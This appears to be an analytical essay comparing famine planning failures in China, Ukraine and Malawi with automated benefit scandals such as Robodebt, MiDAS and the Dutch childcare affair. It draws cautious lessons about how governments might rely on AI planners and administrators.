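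Fan and colleagues inferred what the leaders knew from how central and provincial officials distributed grain. The central government decided how much each province had to send elsewhere, and provincial officials decided how much of the procured grain to give back to their own villages. In 1959 and 1960, the provinces with the worst famine gave back more, which suggests that their officials knew people were starving. But the central government didn't systematically reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961.

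The usual ways of learning about a famine had stopped working. With private markets closed, prices couldn't rise to signal a shortage. Newspapers reported only successes. The national statistics bureau had no local offices and depended on staff who answered to local leaders. Its director advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased those leaders, while keeping the real figures in case the central government later asked for them. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, and local officials hid the deaths. Mao learned of them on 24 October 1960. He then sent his colleagues and bodyguards to find out what was happening in the villages.

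This evidence complicates Meng and colleagues' account of inflexible quotas. When floods ruined harvests in 1954, the government cut grain procurement from Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain there. Fan and colleagues argue that the system could adjust when the leaders knew about a bad harvest, and that false information caused the rigidity of 1959 and 1960. Meng and colleagues reply, in effect, that the 1954 adjustments weren't in proportion to the losses. Both could be right, because a system that adjusts a little after a well-publicised flood may not adjust at all to losses that officials hide.

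Using county records, Kasahara and Li found that grain exports raised death rates less in counties near railways and in those with more Communist Party members. They suggest that provincial governments could more easily confirm shortages in these counties and adjust their demands for grain.

But Fan and colleagues assume that the central government would have helped if it had known, so they can't use the lack of help to prove that the leaders would have cared.

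### Incompetence, ideology and intent

The leaders did receive some warnings. A few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find solutions themselves. Months later, these officials reported that the shortages were under control, when they had got worse. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap and the false harvest reports at a party meeting in Lushan in 1959, and Mao purged him. After that, other officials were even less likely to report bad news.

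There is still a reasonable case that Mao didn't knowingly accept millions of deaths for the sake of industrialisation. Fan and colleagues point out that peasants were the party's base of support, that the famine weakened Mao's position, and that he reversed most of the policies once he accepted how bad it was. In 1957 he had warned party members not to repeat what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. The historian Lucien Bianco (2016), in *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines*, also finds no murderous intent on Mao's part, and blames incoherent policies and an unwillingness to recognise and correct errors.

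The forecasts and quotas were incompetent by the definition used here, because the government wanted the countryside fed well enough to keep farming and instead got starvation and a collapse in harvests. Other causes of the famine were choices about who should go without food. The state fed the cities first because it feared unrest there, and it kept exporting grain to pay for machinery. Kasahara and Li calculate that the 9.6 million tonnes exported during the Great Leap could have met the food needs of at least 16.7 million people for three years. Better forecasts might have changed how much grain went to the cities and abroad, but the government's priorities would have been the same.

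Coercion made both the mistakes and the choices deadlier. Armed detachments searched for hidden grain and took even the seed. Peasants became politically suspect if they complained of hunger, and the travel ban kept them in places that had run out of food. Without force, many people would have responded to the same bad forecasts by hiding grain, buying it or leaving. So the 32 to 43 percent of deaths attributed to the quotas doesn't measure the share caused by honest error.

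The Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933 shows that a similar pattern can be misleading. It killed about 7 million people, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine. The state again took too much grain from productive regions, and Meng and colleagues, including Qian, suggested that inflexible quotas might help explain this famine too. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) later compared provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain, death rates were higher where ethnic Ukrainians made up a larger share of the population, even outside Ukraine. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, grain production made no difference to death rates.

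The state also took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians, even when their harvests were similar. Markevich and colleagues estimate that this explains about half the effect of anti-Ukrainian bias on deaths. If ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower.

Historians still disagree about whether Stalin intended to starve Ukrainians. Nobody has found an order from him to do so, and R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame bad weather and policies that were not specifically anti-Ukrainian. Markevich and colleagues' evidence makes that explanation hard to defend for the extra Ukrainian deaths, although it doesn't show what Stalin intended. Bianco considers the Ukrainians who died in the spring of 1932 victims of foolish and cruel policies, but thinks that from that autumn Stalin probably used hunger as a weapon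 against them. In China, the dead were not mainly from ethnic minorities. The Chinese famine is therefore much better evidence about administrative failure, though it is far from a pure case.

### What carries over to an AI planner

The famine shows directly that a planning system run by people can starve regions that grow plenty of food. That an AI system could do the same is an inference, and the strongest support for it is the arithmetic of the production gap, which would apply equally to fixed quotas set by an AI planner. A more accurate forecaster would make large gaps rarer, but a government that trusted its forecasts more might also take a larger share of the expected surplus and leave less room for error. After the famine, China kept much the same quota system but cut the share it took from almost 30 percent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965, and it had no more famines.

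Slow communication is the part of the Chinese case that applies least to an AI planner. In the late 1950s, a committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions, and reports from remote areas could take weeks to arrive. An AI system could recalculate every quota on the day the harvest figures came in. In the example, that would leave both regions with 197.5 kg if the figures were true.

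But recalculating quotas quickly gives regions a new reason to lie. Suppose region A has 340 kg of grain but reports 300, while B honestly reports 255. The planner counts 555 kg, sets aside 200 for the state and plans to leave each region 177.5 kg. It takes 122.5 kg from A and 77.5 kg from B. A ends up with 217.5 kg, and B goes hungry with 177.5. Meng and colleagues point out that fixed quotas have an advantage here, because a district can't reduce what it owes by lying about its current harvest. Unless it could measure harvests independently, an AI planner would face the same choice between quotas that don't adjust for bad harvests and quotas that reward false reports. Satellite images could help measure crops in the field but are less useful for grain in a shed.

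Targets could also distort reports about the AI system itself. The UAE scores its ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to report that a system works well and to describe its failures as minor. Nothing suggests that this has happened in the UAE, and the penalties are far milder than those in Mao's China. But officials may make their reports more favorable just to protect a budget or a promotion.

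Officials' fear of reporting bad news did much to keep the Chinese famine hidden for so long, as did a controlled press, closed markets and a ban on leaving. Officials under an AI planner would have the same fear only in countries where they already risk prison or worse for such reports. Where newspapers can report hunger and people can buy food elsewhere or move, a bad quota should be discovered much sooner. The Chinese death toll is therefore a poor guide to the harm an AI planner's mistake would do there.

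## A wrong forecast and an empty reserve: the Malawi famine of 2002

In early 2002, at least several hundred people died of hunger or hunger-related illness in Malawi, a poor country in southern Africa where most people live mainly on maize. The famine was far smaller than the Chinese one, and it happened in a country with elections and private newspapers. Specialists made or shaped most of the decisions that led to it: crop statisticians, managers of the grain reserve, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and food analysts who advised foreign donors. They relied on one another's figures, and some of the most important ones were wrong.

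### Selling the reserve

In July 1999, Malawi put its strategic grain reserve under an independent trust, the National Food Reserve Agency. Devereux (2002) explains in *The Malawi Famine of 2002* that donors wanted the agency to cover its own costs, so it started without capital. It took out a commercial loan and bought 167,000 tonnes of maize after the good harvest of 1999. Another very good harvest the next year pushed prices down. The agency could sell its maize only at a heavy loss, and it still had to pay interest on the loan.

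In December 2000, the Government of Malawi told the IMF in a memorandum that its stocks were "far in excess" of what disaster relief required. It planned to cut them to 60,000 tonnes. A British minister later told parliament the reasoning, which was that a reserve of that size, together with an early warning system, should allow time to import food (Hansard, 2002).

Malawians ate about 143,000 tonnes of maize a month, so a reserve of 60,000 tonnes would have fed the country for less than two weeks. But the reserve only had to fill the gap between what people needed and what they had. Forecasters estimated in June 2001 that this gap would be 273,000 tonnes over a year. At that rate, the reserve would have lasted more than two and a half months. The plan could work if somebody noticed the gap early and imports arrived quickly.

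The agency didn't stop at 60,000 tonnes, and its stock fell from 175,000 tonnes in August 2000 to almost nothing a year later. The IMF had advised exporting the surplus because selling it at home would lower prices for farmers. Devereux reports exports of 35,000 tonnes, while *Malawi's Food Crisis*, by the economist Lawrence Rubey, puts them at 26,711 tonnes. Rubey worked for the American aid agency USAID but was giving a personal view. The agency sold most of the rest inside Malawi, and about 60,000 tonnes remain unexplained.

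### Counting cassava that didn't exist

Floods in February and March 2001 reduced the maize harvest from 2.5 million tonnes to 1.7 million. Official forecasters lowered their estimate three times, and in April many people still expected the harvest to be adequate. The agency was selling its maize during the same months.

By June the forecasters had recognised the maize shortfall of 273,000 tonnes, but they believed other crops would more than make up for it. The Famine Early Warning System (FEWSNET), an American-funded network that advised governments and donors, counted cassava and potatoes as well as maize and predicted a food surplus equivalent to about 438,000 tonnes of maize. According to ActionAid, a development charity, early estimates showed root and tuber production rising by 30 percent. FEWSNET was still reporting a national surplus in January 2002, when people were already starving.

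The official figures for cassava and sweet potatoes were far too high. In April and May 2002, experts from two United Nations food agencies, FAO and WFP, visited every farming region to check that year's crop estimates. They divided the cassava figure by 3.5 and the sweet potato figure by 1.5. The ministry had probably counted some mixed fields as if they held a single crop, and some of the cassava would not be ready to eat that year.

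Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. The official figures implied more than half a tonne of root crops per person per year, or about 1.5 kg a day for everyone, including babies. The figures for 2001 were only slightly lower.

The people responsible for the numbers also had reasons to like them. The Ministry of Agriculture wanted to show that its policy of moving farmers away from maize was working. USAID supported that policy and funded FEWSNET, which accepted the ministry's figures uncritically, according to *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008). Cassava prices were rising almost in step with maize prices, which would have been strange if cassava had been plentiful.

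### A correct warning and a late response

Charities working in villages reported unusual price rises as early as August 2001. In October, Save the Children predicted a famine unless maize became cheaper by early 2002. Its staff had collected the evidence almost by chance, during a training exercise in Mchinji district. They asked how households normally got food and money, then calculated how a shock would affect them.

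Poor households in Mchinji grew about half their food and earned the rest through casual farm work. After the bad harvest, more people needed that work, so each could earn less, and the price of maize rose. Save the Children estimated that poor households would be 30 percent short of food over the year, or 3.6 months' worth. Most of the shortage would come in the months before the next harvest. If it all fell within six months, households would be 60 percent short during that time.

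In November, several agencies, including FEWSNET, reached essentially the opposite conclusion in an assessment. They accepted that the maize harvest had been poor but said other crops were "playing a big role in supplementing and substituting for maize". They also described people in the south as "more enterprising" in finding ways to earn money. These details come from the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The failure of early warning in Malawi in 2001*. John Seaman, who wrote it, worked for Save the Children and so was defending his own organisation's forecast, but later events support his account.

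The government and donors rejected Save the Children's warning because official statistics showed enough food. When prices rose, they blamed Malawians' preference for maize, although many people were travelling to cassava-growing areas looking for anything to eat. Kydd, Dorward and Vaughan (2002), in *The Humanitarian Crisis in Southern Africa*, find it extraordinary that so few decision-makers treated prices as a warning. The price of maize had risen from about 4 kwacha per kg in June to 17 in October, and Malawi already had an extensive system of market surveys.

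By early 2002, maize cost 40 kwacha per kg or more in some villages, while a day's farm work paid about 20. A labourer who could find work there could buy about half a kilogram of maize at most with a day's wage, to feed a whole family. So many people sold their animals that the price of a goat in Mchinji fell from 600–1,000 kwacha in November to 150–500 in February.

In August 2001 the government had the reserve agency borrow $33 million and order 150,000 tonnes of maize from South Africa, for delivery between October and December. Neighbouring countries were buying there too, floods had damaged roads and railways, and a derailed train blocked one route for weeks. Only about 15,000 tonnes a month arrived instead of 50,000. At that rate, deliveries were 105,000 tonnes behind by the end of December. Even a full reserve of 60,000 tonnes would have covered little more than half of that shortfall.

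Donors changed their minds after surveys in Salima district found that child malnutrition had doubled, from 9.3 percent in December to 19 percent in February. President Bakili Muluzi declared a state of disaster on 27 February, more than four months after Save the Children's prediction.

### How many people died

Nobody kept official statistics on deaths from hunger. Devereux calls 300 to 500 a widely accepted lower estimate and says that lists of the dead compiled by civil society groups point to between 1,000 and 3,000. *Sustained Efforts Needed to Help Southern Africa Recover from Food Crisis* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a Malawian disaster official who put the toll at 1,200.

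Devereux and Zoltan Tiba later produced a much higher range of 46,000 to 85,000 by scaling up local surveys, Rubin reports. In one survey of 43 villages with 19,752 inhabitants, people reported 122 hunger-related deaths. The same rate across the country would mean about 70,000. But roughly one adult in six had HIV, and some of those who died hungry might have died that year anyway, so hunger-related deaths weren't necessarily extra deaths. The lowest figures, on the other hand, may miss deaths in villages that nobody visited. Rubin concludes that the famine caused thousands of extra deaths, which seems reasonable, but the evidence can't support a precise number.

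### Who was responsible

The fiercest argument has been over who was to blame for selling the reserve. Britain's development minister, Clare Short, told parliament that the IMF had suggested reducing and rotating the stock and that "Malawi sold the lot", according to Hansard. Another British minister said the IMF had set no condition about grain and had no role in developing the policy.

The second part of that statement is hard to accept. IMF staff in Malawi told Devereux that they had "strongly advised" the government to cut the reserve to between 30,000 and 60,000 tonnes, though not to sell all of it. They defended the exports as sensible given the harvest forecast at the time: "The advice would have been correct if the information was correct." The government had also put its plan to reduce the reserve in a memorandum supporting a request for an IMF loan. That gave it a reason to follow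 the IMF's advice even without a formal condition. But there is no evidence that the IMF told it to empty the store. Even ActionAid's critical report called that idea a "fallacy", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *What was IMF role in Malawi famine?*

Mismanagement, and possibly corruption, caused some of the harm. Malawi's Anti-Corruption Bureau found that poor control of the reserve let companies and individuals profit from the shortage, which cost the government about $40 million. Critics alleged that people with political connections bought maize cheaply from the reserve and resold it after the government trebled the price. If so, part of the disaster resulted from deliberate profiteering rather than honest mistakes.

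Donors were also slow to respond. In August 2001 the agriculture minister warned them of a large food deficit, but they were sceptical, perhaps because they trusted the cassava figures or were too angry about corruption to listen. Britain, the European Union and the United States suspended aid programmes that November, and some donors wanted an explanation for the missing maize before they would send food.

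Rubin considers Malawi's poor relationship with donors the main cause of the famine and compares it with 1992, when drought left a maize harvest less than half the size of 2001's. The country was then a dictatorship and its reserves were also low, but no famine followed. It received 234,000 tonnes of cereal aid in 1992 and 48,000 tonnes in 2002. Prompt aid can evidently replace a reserve, so the empty reserve alone doesn't explain the deaths in 2002.

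Rubey argues that the sale didn't cause the crisis, because most of the maize stayed in Malawi and the reserve was small compared with the deficit. That is true of the shortage after the poor harvest of 2002, which Rubey put at 600,000 tonnes, but the original reserve would have covered 61 percent of the 273,000 tonnes missing in 2001. GAO agrees that the sale didn't cause the crisis, but says 60,000 tonnes of maize could have eased the early shortages, when many of the deaths occurred.

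### Famine without a fall in food

The economist Amartya Sen made two famous claims about famine that are relevant to Malawi. The first, from *Poverty and Famines* (1981), is that people starve because they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen even when the total supply hasn't fallen. A person's "entitlement", in Sen's terms, is the food they can obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others.

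Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed roughly 3 million people in British-ruled India. By Sen's figures, Bengal had only about 5 percent less food that year than its average for the previous five years, and 13 percent more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But heavy wartime spending helped push up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Suppose a labourer earns 10 rupees a week and rice costs 2 rupees per kg, so a week's work buys 5 kg. If the wage rises to 12 rupees and the price to 6, a week's work buys only 2 kg, even if the shops hold as much rice as before.

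Sen argued that British officials were roughly right about how much food Bengal had but wrong about what causes famines. Critics such as the economist Peter Bowbrick reply that the harvest statistics were unreliable and that a cyclone and crop disease had caused a serious shortage. Even if the critics are right, officials can't tell from the total amount of food who will be able to eat.

Malawi's maize harvest dropped by a third, so the famine did follow a fall in food production. But Sen's theory explains why the national surplus would have done little to help the hungry even if it had existed. Farmers grew most of the cassava in the north and near Lake Malawi, largely for their own families, while labourers in other districts couldn't afford maize. Save the Children asked how poor households would get food, and its forecast was right. The agencies that added up the country's crops overestimated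 the total, and even an accurate total wouldn't have shown whether poor households could get food. An AI system could forecast the national harvest perfectly and still make the mistake of relying on that total.

### Whether elections and a free press prevent famine

Sen's second claim is that "major famines do not occur in democracies", as Rubin quotes it. Elected leaders must face the voters, and a free press makes it hard to hide mass hunger. Sen contrasted independent India, which has avoided major famines, with China under Mao.

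Rubin tested the claim on Malawi. Ninety-four percent of registered voters took part in the 1999 election, which international observers judged substantially free and fair. More than 20 newspapers had appeared after the return to multiparty politics. The state controlled the main radio stations and government supporters attacked journalists, but Rubin found no sign that anyone censored coverage of the famine. A former deputy agriculture minister worried openly that the government would lose votes in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly.

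Whether Malawi refutes Sen depends partly on the disputed death toll. In *Ending Famine in the Twenty-First Century*, Devereux (2003) describes a scale on which a famine is minor below 1,000 deaths, moderate below 10,000 and major from 10,000 up to 100,000. Malawi would be a clear exception to a rule about major famines if 46,000 people died, but not if 500 or even 3,000 did.

The case also shows two weaknesses in the way democracy is supposed to help, since attention can come too late and blame can be hard to assign. Devereux points out that international journalists arrived only when people were already dying, and that the government and donors had dismissed evidence from churches and local groups. Sources also disagree about how far the government was at fault. Devereux says Muluzi at first denied the crisis, while Rubin stresses the early appeal to donors.

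The second weakness is that Malawians could vote out their president but not the IMF, USAID or the analysts at FEWSNET, whose judgements helped determine how much grain and aid the country had. Similarly, if a government relied on a foreign company's AI system for its food forecasts, voters could punish the ministers who chose the system but would have much less influence over the company that could correct it.

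### When one forecast controls the reserve

A country with enough food in store can survive a bad forecast, and one with little can survive if it notices a shortage early. A country is in much greater danger if the same forecast determines both how much food it stores and when it gets a warning.

Suppose a country will be short of 30,000 tonnes of grain a month for five months, and imports take two months to arrive. A reserve of 60,000 tonnes covers the first two months. If the government orders imports as soon as the shortage begins, they arrive just as the reserve runs out. If it waits three months because it believes a forecast of plenty, they arrive after the shortage is over. The table shows how many tonnes of food would be missing in each case.

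| Reserve (tonnes) | Imports ordered on time | Imports ordered three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| None | 60,000 | 150,000 |

A confident forecast makes a large reserve look wasteful, so the government has reason to move down the table to a smaller one. If the forecast is wrong, it also moves the government to the right-hand column. If each safeguard fails in one year out of ten, both fail in the same year about once a century when the failures are independent, but once a decade when one forecast controls both.

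Malawi fits this pattern only partly. The government set its reserve target of 60,000 tonnes before the floods, after two excellent harvests and under pressure from debt, so the wrong forecast for 2001 can't explain the target. But the forecast made it seem safe to keep selling from the reserve that spring and less urgent to refill it. The same belief in plentiful food made donors slow to respond. Selling the last 60,000 tonnes was a separate failure, since it broke the government's own policy.

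An AI administrator could plausibly repeat this failure. A ministry might well use one AI model to set the reserve, schedule imports and watch for shortages, because that is cheaper and keeps the plans consistent. If the model learned from inflated cassava figures, it would get all three wrong. An AI system could also do better than Malawi's experts did by checking the cassava figures against market prices every day. Those prices were available in 2001. But the system would need authority to act on the prices when they contradicted the official statistics.

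Large reserves are expensive, and caution can also lead to mistakes. For the following year, the government and donors expected traders to bring in about 100,000 tonnes of maize informally from Tanzania and Mozambique. According to SARPN's *The Malawi Experience 2001-3*, traders seem to have brought in much more. The government had by then ordered 350,000 tonnes for about $90 million. In 2003, FAO found that the reserve agency was struggling to sell 151,000 tonnes. Hansard (2003) records that Malawi nevertheless raised its reserve target from 60,000 to 100,000 tonnes. During a later drought, when the country was short of 790,000 tonnes of maize, the reserve fell as low as 6,000 tonnes, according to CSIS's *Drought-Ravaged Malawi Faces Largest Humanitarian Emergency in its History*.

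## Automated benefit decisions that harmed hundreds of thousands

People made the fatal decisions in China and Malawi, but more recently, governments in several rich countries have let computer programs help decide which benefit claimants owed money or had committed fraud. Wrong decisions continued for years. These programs used little or no AI and harmed far fewer people than a famine, but they show how an elected government behaves when an automated system with real authority repeats the same kind of mistake thousands of times.

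### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight. Claimants report what they earned in each fortnight, and the more they earned, the less they receive. Employers report earnings to the tax office too, but often as one figure for the whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used those yearly figures to look for people who had underreported their income. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

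1. The department obtained a person's income for the year from the tax office.
2. A program divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had reported correctly.
5. If they didn't, it demanded part of the benefit back.

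Suppose someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year and then loses their job. For the other 13 fortnights, they truthfully report no income and receive the full benefit. Their income for the year is $16,900, which the program spreads evenly as $650 a fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work.

To see what that does, take a simplified benefit of $550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone earning $650 would be entitled to only $300, so each payment looks $250 too high:

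13 × $250 = $3,250

The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which brings the debt to $3,575. The person actually owes nothing.

These errors don't cancel out over the year. If the person had really earned $650 every fortnight, they would also have qualified for $300 in each of the 13 fortnights they worked, or $3,900 in total. The scheme checked only for overpayments, though, so averaging could create a debt but not a refund.

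Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Law professor Terry Carney, interviewed in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), says the department's own data showed that only 7 percent of its clients had such stable earnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

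Before Robodebt, the department's staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those most likely to involve overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later compared this process with Robodebt. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week.

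The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. They could need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't reply, the program used the average. The department then took money from their benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors. Some people first heard about their debt from a collector.

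### Counting the people and the money

Sources disagree about the size of Robodebt, partly because they count different things. In approving the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The sums in the Royal Commission's overview are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion and A$746 million.

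Carney counts 794,000 debts but only about 526,000 people, because one person could have several debts. The 526,000 figure may be higher than the 433,000 figure because it includes people whose debts the department calculated from income details those people had supplied, which the court doesn't count as Robodebts.

There is no official total for deaths linked to the scheme. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money. It heard from some of their mothers and was confident there were other such cases, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*. By July 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths in which families thought the scheme had played a part, but he didn't order a full review. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected with a Robodebt.

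In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. That November, on the day a class action was due to go to trial, it agreed to pay a further $112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this covered interest for people whose money the government had taken, and their legal costs.

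The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. They suggested that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two claimants sought to reopen the case, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million in costs. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. About 116,000 people registered for a share. Those who choose a fixed payment will get $1,000 or $1,750, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, about seven years after the scheme stopped.

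### Why Robodebt lasted four years

The public discovered the problem within about four months. The department began sending letters in large numbers in September 2016, and by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had already explained the problem with averaging to the minister. The government ended the practice in November 2019, 34 months after those reports, and nearly all of that delay came from its refusal to accept what it had heard.

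By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, less than a quarter of the eventual 433,000. The 99,404 excludes people from an earlier version of the scheme, in which staff did the averaging, but a large share of the harm still came after the fault was public knowledge.

The government had also received warnings before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The paper that went to the cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal advice, and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. In a pilot that year, about 60 percent of people didn't respond to the letters. Officials drafted a report on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it. One official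 told the Royal Commission that staff were afraid to deliver bad news. Officials in China had the same fear during the famine, though the worst the Australian staff faced was a damaged career.

Outside checks also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in early 2017 and concluded that it followed the law, but officials had misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 advice. Claimants could go to a tribunal, though only about 5 debts in 10,000 reached it. Carney says the tribunal ruled against Robodebt 220 times. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It never filed an appeal, which would have made the rulings public.

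In 2018 a law firm sent the department responsible for benefits policy a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The practice ended only after two claimants went to the Federal Court and the government's most senior legal adviser agreed with them.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet paper, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

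### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $44 million computer system called MiDAS. The agency needed money. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency also hoped to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

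MiDAS searched claims going back as far as 2007 for signs of fraud and could find a person guilty without anyone examining the case. Some of its data was missing or corrupt, and it accused some people who had never received unemployment benefits. Charette points out in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency refused to explain exactly what had gone wrong. Outsiders therefore can't trace the failure to a single rule, as they can with Robodebt.

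The system sent accusations to addresses that were often years out of date, and the accused had 30 days to appeal. Anyone who didn't had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of 400 percent. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, a lawyer who represented some of the accused, gives the example of someone who had received $10,000:

$10,000 + 4 × $10,000 = $50,000

The state also charged interest and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people went bankrupt or lost their homes.

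Lawyers discovered the problem when unusually many people appealed and the agency couldn't support its accusations. The agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own in August or September 2015, after almost two years. By then it was under pressure from the federal government and facing a lawsuit. A later review of the findings produced these figures.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
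|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The lower error rate in the second row doesn't prove that people caught half of the mistakes, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with a person involved, almost half of the accusations were false, perhaps because staff deferred to the program.

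Many accounts give an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Those cases may not have been typical of the rest. Kohl applies the 93 percent rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 false accusations, 12,000 more than the fuller review supports.

The agency apologised and refunded many people, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. But Kohl reported that year that the agency was still taking money from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treated their cases as closed.

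### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the exact amount with the tax authority later. The authority used a risk model trained on past cases to decide which applications to check. The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, and the country's data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency.

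The model only picked people for investigation. Much of the damage came from a rule that officials applied afterwards. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority took back the entire benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parent can prove paying only €800 of the remaining €1,000. The parent had to repay all €9,000 under this rule, whereas a proportional rule would have let them keep 98 percent of the benefit and repay €180.

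Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused payment plans to parents they believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised it to compensate parents. Managers set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

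A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the law and the courts that had upheld it. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### How a wrong rule becomes a mass harm

Automation let mistakes reach many people quickly, but the mistakes cost them money because all three governments made individuals disprove the debt or accusation. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it, but under Robodebt the department could treat a person's failure to respond as proof.

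Suppose the department sends 1,000 letters and, as in the 2015 pilot, 600 people don't respond. If 95 percent of averaged debts are wrong, 570 people receive a wrong debt. If the department had to confirm every debt with the employer first, the same faulty program would waste staff time but produce hardly any wrong debts.

Moving the burden of proof also hides mistakes, especially those affecting the people least able to defend themselves. People who have moved house, can't use the website or are too ill to argue never tell the department it is wrong, so its records show an unpaid debt like any other.

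Governments measured success in a way that made this worse. In the averaging example, the department would count the false debt of $3,575 as money saved, and finding the mistake would reduce its savings. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's finding that managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews and the amount saved. In Michigan, penalties and interest raised the balance of a state fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. Legislators later used $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

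About 80 percent of the letters the Australian department sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 percent an error rate, and the department replied that a letter was only a request for information. The statistic helped the department defend itself, but it was misleading. Both sides overlooked the larger problem that many of the debts existed only because of averaging, so counting them couldn't show whether averaging worked.

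The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt. The scheme instead cost $565.2 million, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

### Whether these cases are evidence about AI

One objection is that these were simple programs and political choices. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed the same until a person changed them. Ministers wanted savings, officials hid legal advice to deliver them, and a better program wouldn't have made either group more honest.

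We can learn almost nothing from these cases about how often a modern AI system would make mistakes, and such a system might well have avoided the mistake of using averages. A current model could read payslips, write to employers and handle 866,857 cases the way staff had handled 20,000 a year. The department would then have had much less reason to use averages.

But Robodebt began with an honest mistake. Two of the officials who developed the idea thought the law allowed averaging, because they misunderstood a section that permitted it in limited circumstances. The Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that it was unlawful. Concealment later kept the scheme going. An AI system could make a similar mistake, and its principals could then conceal it. For AI, these cases are therefore most useful as evidence about governments. Australia and the Netherlands ignored warnings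 for years when a system appeared to save money, despite having free newspapers, independent courts and an ombudsman.

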